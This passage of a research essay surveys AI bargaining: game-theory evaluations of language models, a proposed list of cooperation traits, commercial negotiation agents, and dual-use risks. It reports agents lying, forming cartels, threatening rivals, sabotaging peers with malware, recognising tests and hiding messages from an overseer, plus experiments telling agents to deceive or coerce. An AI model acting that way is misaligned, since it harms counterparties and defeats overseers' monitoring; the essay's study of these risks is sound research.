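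Newer models have the same weakness. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, each with the structure of a classic game. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and racing to deploy them. When two copies of a model played the stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperated 47% of the time on average. Given only the payoffs, without the stories, the models chose the equilibrium, which is to defect, about 91% of the time. Part of this shift may be reasonable, because a story about autonomous weapons gives reasons for restraint that a table of numbers lacks. Still, neither figure measures how cooperative the models are in general. Shuffling the order of the options also cut the models' success by 10.5 percentage points in games where the players only had to pick the same option.

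Models have also read about the classic games in their training data. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that gave perfect answers on textbook games. On unnamed payoff tables, the model came close to the equilibrium in 34% of games with two moves per player and 2% of games with five, even counting the best of four attempts. Training on smaller solved games raised the five-move figure to 61%, so the model could learn the calculation but had not been doing it before.

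Larger models may depend less on recall. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote the rules of familiar games such as tic-tac-toe to disguise them. The models played about as well as before and often named the hidden game in their reasoning. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas were reasoning, because they faced new situations and each had its own style of play. The styles are weaker evidence than the new situations, since differences in training could also produce them.

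Tilli also worries that models behave differently when they recognise a test, and a scenario unlike any current use of LLM agents may be easy to recognise as one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

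It is less clear how much this distorts the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and co-authors, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. Cobben and colleagues examined the written reasoning of ten models and found signs in 0.34% of samples that the model had recognised the test and adjusted to it. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports internal signals suggesting that a model playing a repeated game recognised it as an economic game, though this doesn't show that the model recognised it as a test.

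### Whether cooperation is only incompetence

Tilli also objects that current LLM agents are not very strategic or goal-oriented. A seller's agent that accepts $45 for the bicycle may be generous, or it may not have realised that the buyer would pay more. If an agent cooperates because it cannot work out how to exploit anyone, its cooperation may disappear as it improves, and the earlier test will have given false reassurance.

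Some evidence supports this. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models tended to cooperate by default, even when the strategic situation changed. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes, which are simple statistical tools, on the internal activity of three mid-sized models. The probes read facts about the game, such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card, and were usually more accurate than the models' own answers when asked directly. The models would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had acted optimally on the beliefs that the probes decoded.

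Other models clearly do pursue goals against rivals. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened competitors in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. In another Anthropic experiment, agents instructed to convert the same code into different programming languages tried to stop one another, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

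Incompetence is also a poor explanation for the results of Cobben and colleagues. In their Prisoner's Dilemma stories, two copies of Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast only 2%. The team found no clear relation between a model's general capability and how well its choices served both players. Incompetence could explain why Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, cooperated 77% of the time, but it probably doesn't explain why Opus cooperated.

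So Tilli's claim no longer holds for LLM agents in general, though it may still be true of many smaller ones. She also advises finding out why an agent cooperated before predicting what it will do next, and that advice applies to the strongest models too. The 98% figure alone does not show whether Opus would cooperate with an opponent that exploits it, or after training for a competitive business.

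### Testing one trait at a time

Tilli's alternative requires evidence of how a trait changes the outcome when agents interact, and of how strongly a given agent has that trait. For the first, she cites an experiment by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in which LLM agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. For the second, she cites questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote to test how models reason about decision theory. With both kinds of evidence about the same trait, a developer or regulator would know what to look for in an agent and why it matters.

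Researchers who study a trait can test it through many different tasks. If an agent keeps its promises when it schedules meetings, repays loans and negotiates arms limits, the result depends less on any one scenario. Some of these tasks can also resemble ordinary work, which makes it harder for the agent to recognise that it is being tested.

Researchers can also isolate causes inside games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar the other player was to them, then varied the payoffs, the framing and the amount of reasoning one at a time. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 did not qualitatively change the models' choices. Piatti's result also came from a game, a simulated Tragedy of the Commons. Under Tilli's proposal, researchers would therefore still need games to find out what a trait does, but they would stop treating an agent's score in a game as a prediction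 of how it will behave elsewhere.

Tilli lists 27 traits in five clusters, based on a workshop at a 2025 retreat for cooperative AI researchers.

| Cluster | Traits |
|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Alignment, altruism, positional preferences (such as spite), impartiality, discounting of future rewards |
| Modelling itself and others | Theory of mind (modelling what others want and how they will respond), judging whom to trust, self-awareness, baseline assumptions about unfamiliar agents |
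| Communication and commitments | Transparency, credibility, trustworthiness, persuasiveness, coerciveness, deception |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Accountability, understanding norms, following norms, punishing violations against others, establishing institutions |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Goal-directedness, consistency, rationality and decision theory, identifying equilibria, search for Pareto improvements, assessing coalitions, exploitability |

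Bargaining theory already includes some of these traits. For example, the parameter δ in Rubinstein's model represents how much an agent discounts future rewards. Tilli makes no claim about which traits are desirable, since that depends on an agent's other traits and on where it operates. She expects companies to build some of these traits into agents regardless of the risks, because they are profitable.

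### Three traits that matter in bargaining

Tilli describes each trait in a question or two but does not design tests for it. The examples from bargaining theory suggest what some tests could look like.

**Credibility.** Tilli asks whether an agent can communicate credibly, for instance by sending a costly signal or giving up options. Suppose the bicycle seller has the dealer's standing offer of $50. Nash's solution puts the price at $60 if the buyer believes in this offer and $55 if he doesn't. A seller without an offer could make the same claim, so the buyer has reason to ignore it unless he sees proof. A tester could program a buyer to ignore unproven claims and let the seller's agent buy proof at prices from $1 to $10. An agent that understands credibility will buy the proof only when it costs less than the $5 it adds to the bicycle's price.

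The effect of credible promises on outcomes needs to be tested separately. When Cobben and colleagues added contracts to their Chicken stories, crashes rose from 6% to 38%. With non-binding messages, they rose to 26%. Models that learned that the other driver would swerve often drove straight. The contracts existed only as text in the prompt, so this is evidence about how models respond to promises, but only weak evidence about binding commitments.

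**Coerciveness** is an agent's ability to use threats of harm effectively. Suppose there is no dealer, and the buyer's agent can post a damaging review that would cost the seller $15 and the buyer $2. If the seller fully believes the threat, Nash's price falls from $55 to $48.50. A tester could first tell the agent that it can post reviews, without suggesting a threat, and count how often it threatens the seller. The tester could then order it to apply as much pressure as possible and measure how much of the $6.50 discount it gets. Saying it will buy another bicycle instead would not count, because walking away only withholds a benefit.

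To test whether an agent searches for Pareto improvements, a tester could use Nash's example of Bill and Jack, who gain 8 and 3 by swapping a pen for a book but 12 and 5 from a bigger trade. The tester would first show the agent how much Bill and Jack value each item and ask which trade is better for both. The agent would then negotiate for Bill without knowing Jack's values, starting from an offer to swap the pen for the book. If the agent answers the question correctly but accepts the small swap without asking what else Jack wants, it can recognise an improvement but doesn't look for one. If it answers incorrectly, its failure in the negotiation is weak evidence about how cooperative it is.

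### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

These tests separate capability, what an agent is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Tilli gives deception as an example. If a principal orders an agent to convince a buyer of a dealer's offer that doesn't exist, and the buyer believes it, the agent has the capability to deceive. If the same agent never invents an offer when its only instruction is to get a good price, its propensity to deceive is probably low, at least in that setting. A tester who measured only propensity would miss that a dishonest principal could make this agent lie convincingly with one line of instructions. Measuring only capability would make it look as dangerous as an agent that lies unprompted.

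In the forum version of the essay, subtitled *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, Tilli often combines ability and inclination by asking whether an agent "can and does" do something. Testers can report the two separately. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, analysed both models' ability to tell a test from real use and their inclination to do so.

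Propensities can change quickly with training. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced Claude's cartels and threats to business-specific training and to training to resist hostile agents. When the company left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared, though the model presumably still knew how to form a cartel. Tilli warns that current models' propensities come mainly from training them to be helpful and harmless, so these propensities may reveal little about later agents with other purposes.

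The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded both kinds of test. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) named the evaluation of cooperation-relevant capabilities and of propensities as its two highest priorities. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* lists vengefulness, spite and attachment to a particular idea of fairness among its examples. The foundation notes that a tendency to punish can help or harm cooperation depending on the context, and asks researchers to consider exploitability. An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, so few principals would deploy it. In the companion grant area, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation favours measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses, because many of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both cooperation and harm.

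### Conduct that appears only between agents

Tilli is unsure how much her approach depends on getting the list of traits right. If the list omits or badly defines an important trait, earlier results may lose their value. The traits also overlap. Credibility, for example, depends on understanding the agent being convinced. An agent may also show a trait in one group but not in another.

She would therefore still use simulations to test predictions. Researchers could measure the traits of several agents, predict which pairs will reach agreement, and then let them bargain. If the predictions fail, the list of traits is incomplete or the measurements are wrong.

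A more basic objection is that some conduct depends on the combination of agents, not on the traits of any one of them. Two agents that each commit to demanding 60% will fail to agree, though either could have reached a deal with a more flexible partner. Cobben and colleagues found that average scores were 6 points lower when different models played each other than when copies of the same model did, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the loss.

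Tilli's own foundation has published some of the evidence for this objection. Anderson argues that agents that are safe individually are often not safe in groups. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the group's message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the group changed them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls for studying whole societies of agents as a distinct subject.

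Tilli's 2026 version of the argument, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, is a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR. It adds "interactive properties", which show only in relation to other agents. This meets the objection in principle, but researchers can observe such properties only by letting agents interact, so many of the difficulties of simulation return. The foundation now funds both approaches. It seeks work on how individual traits shape the behaviour of whole systems under *The Science of Agent Networks*, and more realistic simulations, with long interactions, working tools and economic constraints, under *Sandboxes and Testbeds*.

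### Whether bargaining needs a field of its own

If credibility and coerciveness matter in every kind of interaction, it is less obvious why bargaining between AIs should be a separate area of research. It is already studied in economics and in the older research on negotiating software, and cooperative AI covers much of the rest. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI risk, Oesterheld, who first proposed surrogate goals, described the most central problem in cooperative AI as two parties, such as companies or governments, whose AI systems interact with some shared and some conflicting interests. That is close to a definition of AI bargaining. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of an introductory course, assigns reading on bargaining problems.

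A separate research area would still have work that these fields can easily neglect. Economists mostly study people and firms, which cannot show each other their source code or hand a negotiation to a successor that the other side can audit. Most negotiation competitions restrict programs to structured offers, so the programs get little practice with threats or with commitments made before the talks begin. Cooperative AI is a much broader field. In June 2026, the foundation and its partners announced up to $10 million for research on interacting agents, covering testbeds, agent networks, infrastructure and oversight. Applicants could propose simulated marketplaces or study commitment protocols, but none of the four areas was about why negotiations break down.

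Commercial demand will not fill this gap by itself. Companies have good reason to pay for agents that get better prices, and less reason to study a rare conflict that would mostly harm others. A group devoted to bargaining could work out which commitments are dangerous, in what order agents should make commitments, and how agents could agree on a safe Pareto improvement. It could do this within the field of cooperative AI, using Tilli's traits to check whether real agents resemble the idealised ones in its proofs.

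## The case for treating negotiation as an ordinary commercial skill

Economists and firms that treat negotiation as an ordinary commercial skill point out that people and companies pass up worthwhile deals every day because haggling is too much trouble.

The argument builds on the economist Ronald Coase's view that people could settle many conflicts privately if transaction costs were low. These costs are the effort of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce them dramatically. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, hopes that agents will let citizens settle disputes that governments now settle by decree. Both works have ties to the industry. Seb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, though he writes in a personal capacity, and one of the five economists on the 2025 paper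 was working for Amazon. The idea also has support in the public sector, where Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes AI as already "collapsing" transaction costs.

### A deal worth $200 that costs $300 to make

Suppose a company has a one-year, $10,000 contract with a small supplier and pays each invoice after 60 days. The supplier borrows at 24% interest, so getting paid after 15 days would save it about $300. Paying early would cost the company, which borrows at 8%, about $100. Early payment would therefore create a surplus of about $200, and any discount between $100 and $300 would benefit both.

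If agreeing on the change takes each side three hours of staff time at $50 an hour, the negotiation costs $300 in total and neither side bothers. If software instead negotiates for the company at $5 per contract, and the supplier's owner spends half an hour on it, worth $25, a $200 discount leaves the company $95 ahead and the supplier $75 ahead. Across 2,000 such contracts, the combined gains would be $340,000.

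Large companies normally negotiate only with the roughly 20% of suppliers that account for 80% of their spending, and offer the rest standard terms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. Agents can wait longer than people. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating a summer rental 18 months ahead and holds many conversations at once.

Even if agents negotiated for free, the supplier would still have a reason to hide how much early payment is worth to it, so the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified would remain.

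Krier's more ambitious examples run into the same problem. In one, a parent's agent charges diesel trucks to enter the street because a child has asthma, and each truck's agent pays or takes another route. In another, a developer needs the consent of every homeowner nearby, and any of them could hold out for a very large payment. Krier suggests that the owners each tell a program the least they would accept, and that the program then make the developer one offer that pays them all the same amount. He argues that owners would do best to answer honestly, since exaggerating could prevent the deal but wouldn't raise the payment.

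That isn't true of every owner. If three owners would accept $10,000, $12,000 and $20,000, the common payment must be at least $20,000, and the third owner can push it up by claiming $25,000. The program could remove this temptation by setting the payment without using the owners' figures, but the payment would then sometimes be too low for an owner or too high for the developer. Krier also proposes charging owners a percentage of the price they claim. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge an owner who honestly cannot bear to see the street change.

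### What companies have deployed

Most of the commercial evidence comes from procurement, companies' buying from suppliers. Fortune (2021) reported that Walmart was a customer of Pactum, a start-up whose chatbot negotiates contracts. Walmart first used an AI chatbot to renegotiate with small suppliers in one country, then extended it to mid-sized suppliers and other countries. By 2023 its average savings were 7% to 10%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. In return, suppliers got better termination terms, earlier payment or a chance to sell more. In follow-up surveys, 83% of them liked being able to make a counteroffer.

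These savings cover only Walmart's side of the deals. A supplier that cuts its price by 8% in return for terms it hardly values has mostly given money to Walmart. The survey suggests that many suppliers were content, but it doesn't measure what they gained or lost. The chatbot was also much more restricted than an LLM agent that writes its own arguments. Walmart's staff chose the acceptable trade-offs in advance, and the chatbot presented them to a person on the supplier's side.

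Companies have since given their software more authority, though to varying degrees. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart lets AI agree replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, AI negotiates but a human expert approves the final agreement. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes Walmart, Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as using AI at scale to negotiate binding terms.

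The vendors make larger claims. In an undated statement on its website, Pactum says that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software. It also says that Honeywell, an industrial group, has completed over 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. The $55 billion is customers' total spending through the software, not their savings. Better payment terms for a buyer usually mean that it pays later. This is the opposite of the change in the example above and would hurt a supplier that borrows at a high rate. Newer products target narrower markets. In September 2026, Vertice (2026), which sells procurement software, launched an agent called Ana to negotiate software purchases.

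Consumer agents mostly shop at listed prices. An agent can now fill and pay for a grocery cart, as PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports, but each retailer decides whether to allow this. In October, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced a gateway and terms for such agents. Car buying is closer to real bargaining. *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) describes CarEdge, which offers car buyers automated negotiation with dealers. It is an opinion piece built around an interview with CarEdge's chief executive, so it is weak evidence of how well the service works. Markets with agents on both sides, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, are still rare.

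Using these agents also puts users' privacy at risk. Bisaha (2026), in *AI agents can save you money*, reports that people who want the most from an agent must give more personal information to technology companies with a mixed record on user data. In a negotiation, a buyer can lose money directly if their reservation value leaks.

### Courts, identities and proofs

When two purchasing agents fail to agree, their principals usually lose a sale and look for another partner. If one side breaks a contract, the other can sue. Economists thinking of such cases therefore worry less about commitment races than about who is bound by an agent's promise, how to check whom it represents, and which agents a market must admit.

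Krier relies on escrow accounts and reputation systems, backed by courts, to enforce small agreements. Shahidi and colleagues discuss digital identities, which would make it harder for one person to pose as many buyers, and the unsettled question of whether users or developers should pay for an agent's mistakes. They also distinguish an agent a shopper brings from one the platform supplies. The platform's agent may have better data about the goods, but it may also steer the shopper towards whatever earns the platform most. A seller that refuses outside agents can therefore deprive buyers of an independent negotiator, so Kern asks whether sellers should be allowed to refuse them.

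Others want to give agents better facts to bargain with. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market in which a buyer's agent pays the seller, a test laboratory or a trusted reviewer for evidence about a product. Reviewers lose reputation and future income if their reports turn out to be wrong.

All of this assumes an authority that can hold both parties to their word. Krier acknowledges, crediting the economist Daron Acemoglu, that nobody can enforce a contract against a ruler who decides to break it. He hopes that public records and automated audits would make such a breach more damaging to the ruler. He also leaves catastrophic threats, such as engineered pathogens, to the state rather than to bargaining. The disputes that most concern the Center on Long-Term Risk, between states or between AIs beyond the reach of any court, largely have the same enforcement problem. Contract law may be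 enough for a supply agreement but of little use in those disputes.

### Two fair rules and no sale

Even with courts and honest agents, a deal can fail because of the agents' instructions. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller and a buyer who each give an agent a firm rule about how much of a product's value the buyer should keep. The agents see different evidence, so they may disagree about that value.

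Let m_S be the seller's agent's estimate of what the product is worth to the buyer, and m_B the buyer's agent's estimate. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the value, and the buyer insists on a share σ. The seller's agent then asks (1 − η) × m_S, and the buyer's agent pays at most (1 − σ) × m_B. They trade only if

(1 − η) × m_S ≤ (1 − σ) × m_B.

If both principals chose 20%, the condition reduces to m_S ≤ m_B. The sale therefore fails whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate, even though both principals have the same idea of fairness.

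One of Xie's numerical examples, scaled up to dollars, shows how proof can help with this. A software licence is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $3,000 to the buyer, and supplying it costs the seller nothing. Each agent has a clue about which value is right; the seller's is correct 78% of the time and the buyer's 72%. If the seller's clue points to $3,000, its agent estimates the value at $2,560 and asks for 80% of that, or $2,048. The table shows the most the buyer's agent will pay when it relies on its own clue alone, and when the seller proves what its clue was.

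| Seller's clue | Buyer's clue | Price asked | Buyer's limit, own clue only | Buyer's limit, seller's clue proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | $2,048 | $1,952 (no sale) | $2,242 (sale) |
| Good | Bad | $2,048 | $1,248 (no sale) | $1,727 (no sale) |
| Bad | Good | $1,152 | $1,952 (sale) | $1,473 (sale) |
| Bad | Bad | $1,152 | $1,248 (sale) | $958 (no sale) |

Without proof, the agents never trade when the seller's clue is good, even if the buyer's is good too. With proof, they trade when both clues are good but no longer trade when both are bad. These two cases are equally likely, so requiring proof every time doesn't change the number of sales, but the licences sold are worth more on average.

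The buyer may instead suspect that the seller's agent broke its 20% promise. Proof that the agent followed its pricing rule would settle that, but proof of the clue would not. In the table, proof of the rule would not help a buyer's agent that uses only its own clue, because the dispute is about the licence's value. A cleverer agent that knew the rule and trusted the seller to follow it could work out the seller's clue from the price. As Xie notes, separate proof of the clue would then be worth nothing.

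Proof can also change the instructions that principals give. In another of Xie's examples, a seller that cannot prove restraint lets its agent charge whatever earns the most, and the buyer responds by demanding 25% of the value. When the seller can prove that its agent follows a restrained rule, it adopts such a rule, and the buyer demands only 5%. The result depends on the assumption that unproven restraint earns only a fifth of the future goodwill that proven restraint does. Xie does not test the model on real agents.

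Sellers won't reliably supply the right amount of proof either. They have too little reason to pay for it when it mainly saves buyers the cost of checking, and too much when it mainly persuades buyers to pay more.

### Whether a tougher negotiator creates anything

The savings in the early-payment example came from making negotiation cheaper. Making one party's agent better at winning concessions can instead reduce the combined gain. Suppose either party can pay $40 for an upgrade that moves the discount $60 in its favour. Buying it gains a party $20 whatever the other does, so both buy it. The upgrades then cancel out, and the combined gain falls from $170 to $90 because the parties have spent $80 on them.

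A related problem arises when a firm gets better at estimating what each customer will pay. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. Consumers' total gains fell by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers got a lower price. The firm had good reason to use the technology, but its extra profit did not measure the benefit to everyone.

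Defenders of commercial negotiation reply that agents also find better partners and expose bargainers to competition. Suppose the bicycle seller, who would accept $40, meets only a buyer who would pay $60. A sale creates $20 of surplus. If her agent also finds a buyer who would pay $70, the sale can create $30. Because she could sell to the first buyer for up to $60, she and the second buyer bargain over only the $10 between $60 and $70, so a tougher agent has less to win. Competition could also hold down the price of the agents. Shahidi and colleagues argue that top human negotiators are expensive partly because they are scarce, whereas anyone with the software can copy an AI agent at negligible cost. They add that spending could still rise with the stakes if performance depends on computing power, which matters for the upgrade race.

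There is also some evidence that ruthlessness is a poor commercial strategy. PYMNTS reports that warm agents consistently did better than cold ones in an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and that opponents often walked away from an agent told that only winning mattered.

Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easier, but the differences largely remained. Shahidi and colleagues warn that firms may respond to capable shopping agents by making prices harder to compare, and that employers can be overwhelmed with candidates when applying takes little effort. They leave open whether agents will make markets more productive or merely redistribute the gains. Competition also offers the least protection to those who cannot choose another partner, such as a supplier that depends on one large customer,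 or neighbours who share a street.

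## The case for caution: negotiation skills that also serve coercion and deception

A company that buys a negotiating agent mostly wants better deals for itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation instead favors skills that raise social welfare "in a wide range of environments", which it calls cooperative capabilities. Dual-use capabilities may raise welfare in some environments, but they also help an agent deceive, manipulate or disempower others. The foundation wants differential progress, in which cooperative capabilities advance ahead of dual-use ones.

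*Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, explains differential progress with the example of fast cars and seat belts, where the number of road deaths depends partly on which arrives first. Negotiating skills are harder to sort into protective and dangerous ones, because most of the skills that help an agent reach agreements can also help it harm the other party.

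### One deposit, a promise and a threat

Suppose the bicycle's seller and buyer live in different cities. They agree on $55, which would give each a gain of $15, but the buyer has to pay before the seller ships. Once she has the money, the seller would gain $55 instead of $15 by keeping the bicycle too. The buyer can see this, so he doesn't pay and there is no sale.

The seller can fix this by placing $100 with an automated escrow service that destroys the deposit if she takes the money and doesn't ship. Cheating would now cost her $45 overall, so the buyer can safely pay.

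Now suppose the seller has broken into the buyer's computer and threatens to delete his files unless he pays her $50. Losing the files would cost him $100, and deleting them would cost her $20 in effort and legal risk. If he refuses, she gains nothing by deleting them, so he has good reason not to pay. But suppose the escrow service will destroy her $100 deposit if he refuses and she spares the files. He should then expect her to carry out the threat, so he does better to pay. The payoffs are ten times those of a threat game in Clifton's agenda.

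| Seller's commitment | Her payoff if she keeps it | If she breaks it, no deposit | If she breaks it, with deposit | Result with deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship after payment | $15 | $55 | −$45 | Both gain $15 |
| Delete the files after a refusal | −$20 | $0 | −$100 | Seller gains $50, buyer loses $50 |

The same commitment device can support an even split or a ransom. The promise creates $30 of surplus, while the threat only moves $50 from one party to the other. The threat can also go wrong if the buyer has posted his own deposit, which he loses if he ever pays a ransom. If the seller finds out too late, she deletes the files and the two of them lose $120. If she had known in advance, she would have had no reason to threaten him, so the ability to commit can also protect an agent from coercion.

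*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) suggests that joint commitments, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than unilateral ones. An escrow service could apply this by accepting only commitments that both parties sign. A buyer would sign a seller's promise to ship, but not a threat to delete the buyer's files. The law already makes a similar distinction, since, as Clifton notes, it typically doesn't let people who make threats ask to be locked up for failing to carry them out.

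Requiring two signatures would not stop every abuse, though, because victims would willingly sign some promises that help their attackers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, points out that ransomware works better when the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data.

A binding commitment can also cause a disaster that nobody intended. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The system deterred an attack because it was hard to stop, but that would also have made a false alarm hard to correct. AI agents could create the same trade-off in other disputes, since a threat may be most credible when no human can cancel it. Giving humans a veto doesn't always help. In 2003 an automated American missile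 defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

### Understanding, punishing and teaching other agents

Bill and Jack found their better trade by each learning what the other valued. An agent that works out how much Jack wants the book can use that knowledge to propose a swap that suits him, or to invent a rival who is about to take the book.

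Communication skills are just as hard to separate into cooperative and harmful ones. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a cooperative agent has to send messages that others will take as honest and recognise when others are lying. Liars need the first skill too, but if developers kept agents from modelling other minds at all, they would make honest agents easier to fool.

Sanctioning, the ability to punish, can support cooperation as well as coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that social norms cannot function among agents that cannot sanction one another, and contracts work partly because each party accepts a punishment for breaking them. Suppose several agents fish a shared lake, and each could gain $10 by exceeding its quota. If the others can impose a $15 penalty, overfishing loses money and the stock survives. But an agent that can impose the penalty whenever it likes can also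 demand up to $15 from a neighbour who has kept to the quota. To prevent this, the group needs rules about when a penalty applies and someone to enforce them.

Agents can also influence how others learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. A simple form is to keep playing the same move until the other player adapts, and its effect depends on the game. In the version of Chicken in Clifton's agenda, a learner facing a driver who always goes straight loses 10 by going straight too and only 1 by swerving, so it learns to swerve. The other driver then gains 1 in every round. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for hares. With Clifton's payoffs, a learner whose partner always goes for the stag gets 3 by joining in and 2 by chasing hares, so it learns to join in, and both hunters get the best available result.

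*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* noted in February 2025 that nobody had really transferred opponent shaping to LLM agents. By October, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) had done so. In repeated games including the Prisoner's Dilemma, LLM agents steered their opponents' learning towards outcomes that maximised their own payoffs. In other games, including a Stag Hunt, they guided opponents towards outcomes that benefited both players. These games are far simpler than a contract negotiation, but the experiments confirm that the same method can serve a player's own gain or mutual benefit.

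### Human misuse and misaligned agents

In the ransom example, the seller might give the orders to an agent that is aligned with her, in the sense that it does exactly what she wants. Better alignment with her would only make the agent carry out the extortion more reliably. Developers can train agents to refuse such orders, platforms can check who is using the agents, and courts can hold the user liable.

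Even if an honest seller asks only for a good price, an agent with goals she doesn't share could decide to demand a ransom. Checks that keep criminals from hiring the agent would not prevent this. The agent could also use its skills against the seller, for instance by deceiving her about how it got the money. For this reason the Cooperative AI Foundation considers a misaligned system much more dangerous if it is good at influencing others. It advises great care in advancing such abilities until researchers are confident that they can solve alignment.

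A developer therefore has to guard against both misaligned agents and people who use obedient agents for extortion, because solving either problem would leave the other.

### Deals at someone else's expense

Agents can also do harm by bargaining well with one another. Suppose two dealers can each supply a bicycle at a cost of $40, and customers will pay up to $70. If the dealers compete, the price falls towards $40 and customers keep most of the $30 surplus. If their agents agree to charge $65 and divide the customers between them, the dealers earn $25 on every bicycle and each customer keeps only $5. Judged only by the dealers' gains, this is excellent negotiation, because the agreement leaves both principals better off.

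*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the term collusion for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In law and economics, the term usually means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that there is no clear technical distinction between collusion and cooperation. The difference depends on who else the deal affects and whether society wants the parties to compete. A benchmark that scores only how well the negotiating agents do for themselves would give the two dealers' agents a perfect score.

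Software doesn't need to be very advanced to have this effect. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that adjust prices to demand, competitors' prices and other data. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a study by Assad and co-authors that found adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. The larger increase with two competitors is consistent with collusion, which is easier to sustain between two sellers than among many. The algorithms may have learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages, so a regulator looking for a secret agreement might not find one.

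Agents that exchange messages may be able to hide their agreements. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Motwani and co-authors in which GPT-4, now an old model, passed hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. GPT-2 couldn't do it. This matters for AI safety as well as for markets, because several proposed safeguards rely on one AI system to check another and would fail if the two colluded.

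Remedies for collusion are less developed than methods for showing that it can happen. One possible remedy is to make sellers choose their prices from a coarser grid, which Cartea and co-authors found makes collusion harder. Most such research covers narrow economic settings, and it is unclear whether the remedies would work on agents that can discuss their plans in ordinary language.

### Measuring coercion between agents

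Researchers who want cooperative abilities to advance ahead of coercive ones need a way to measure both. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher, received the Cooperative AI Foundation's first early-career grant to develop practical measures of coercive capabilities and model the risks at different levels of capability. The grant is 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025 and 2026. Hatz leads a group on AI governance at a centre for nuclear disarmament, as Uppsala University's *International AI Governance* describes, and studies coercion and deception.

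In November 2026 Hatz and eight co-authors published *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Tilli, wants researchers to study agents' traits. The paper tests the abilities that Hatz's project set out to measure, though its acknowledgements don't mention the grant. The team knew of no earlier attempt to evaluate coercion between AI agents as a separate capability. They define persuasion as changing the target's reasoning with arguments, information or framing, deception as giving the target false information, and coercion as threatening and imposing costs.

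In one test, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. When the first agent was told to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs. The team then told it to use one of the three kinds of influence.

| Instruction | Got its preferred slot | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

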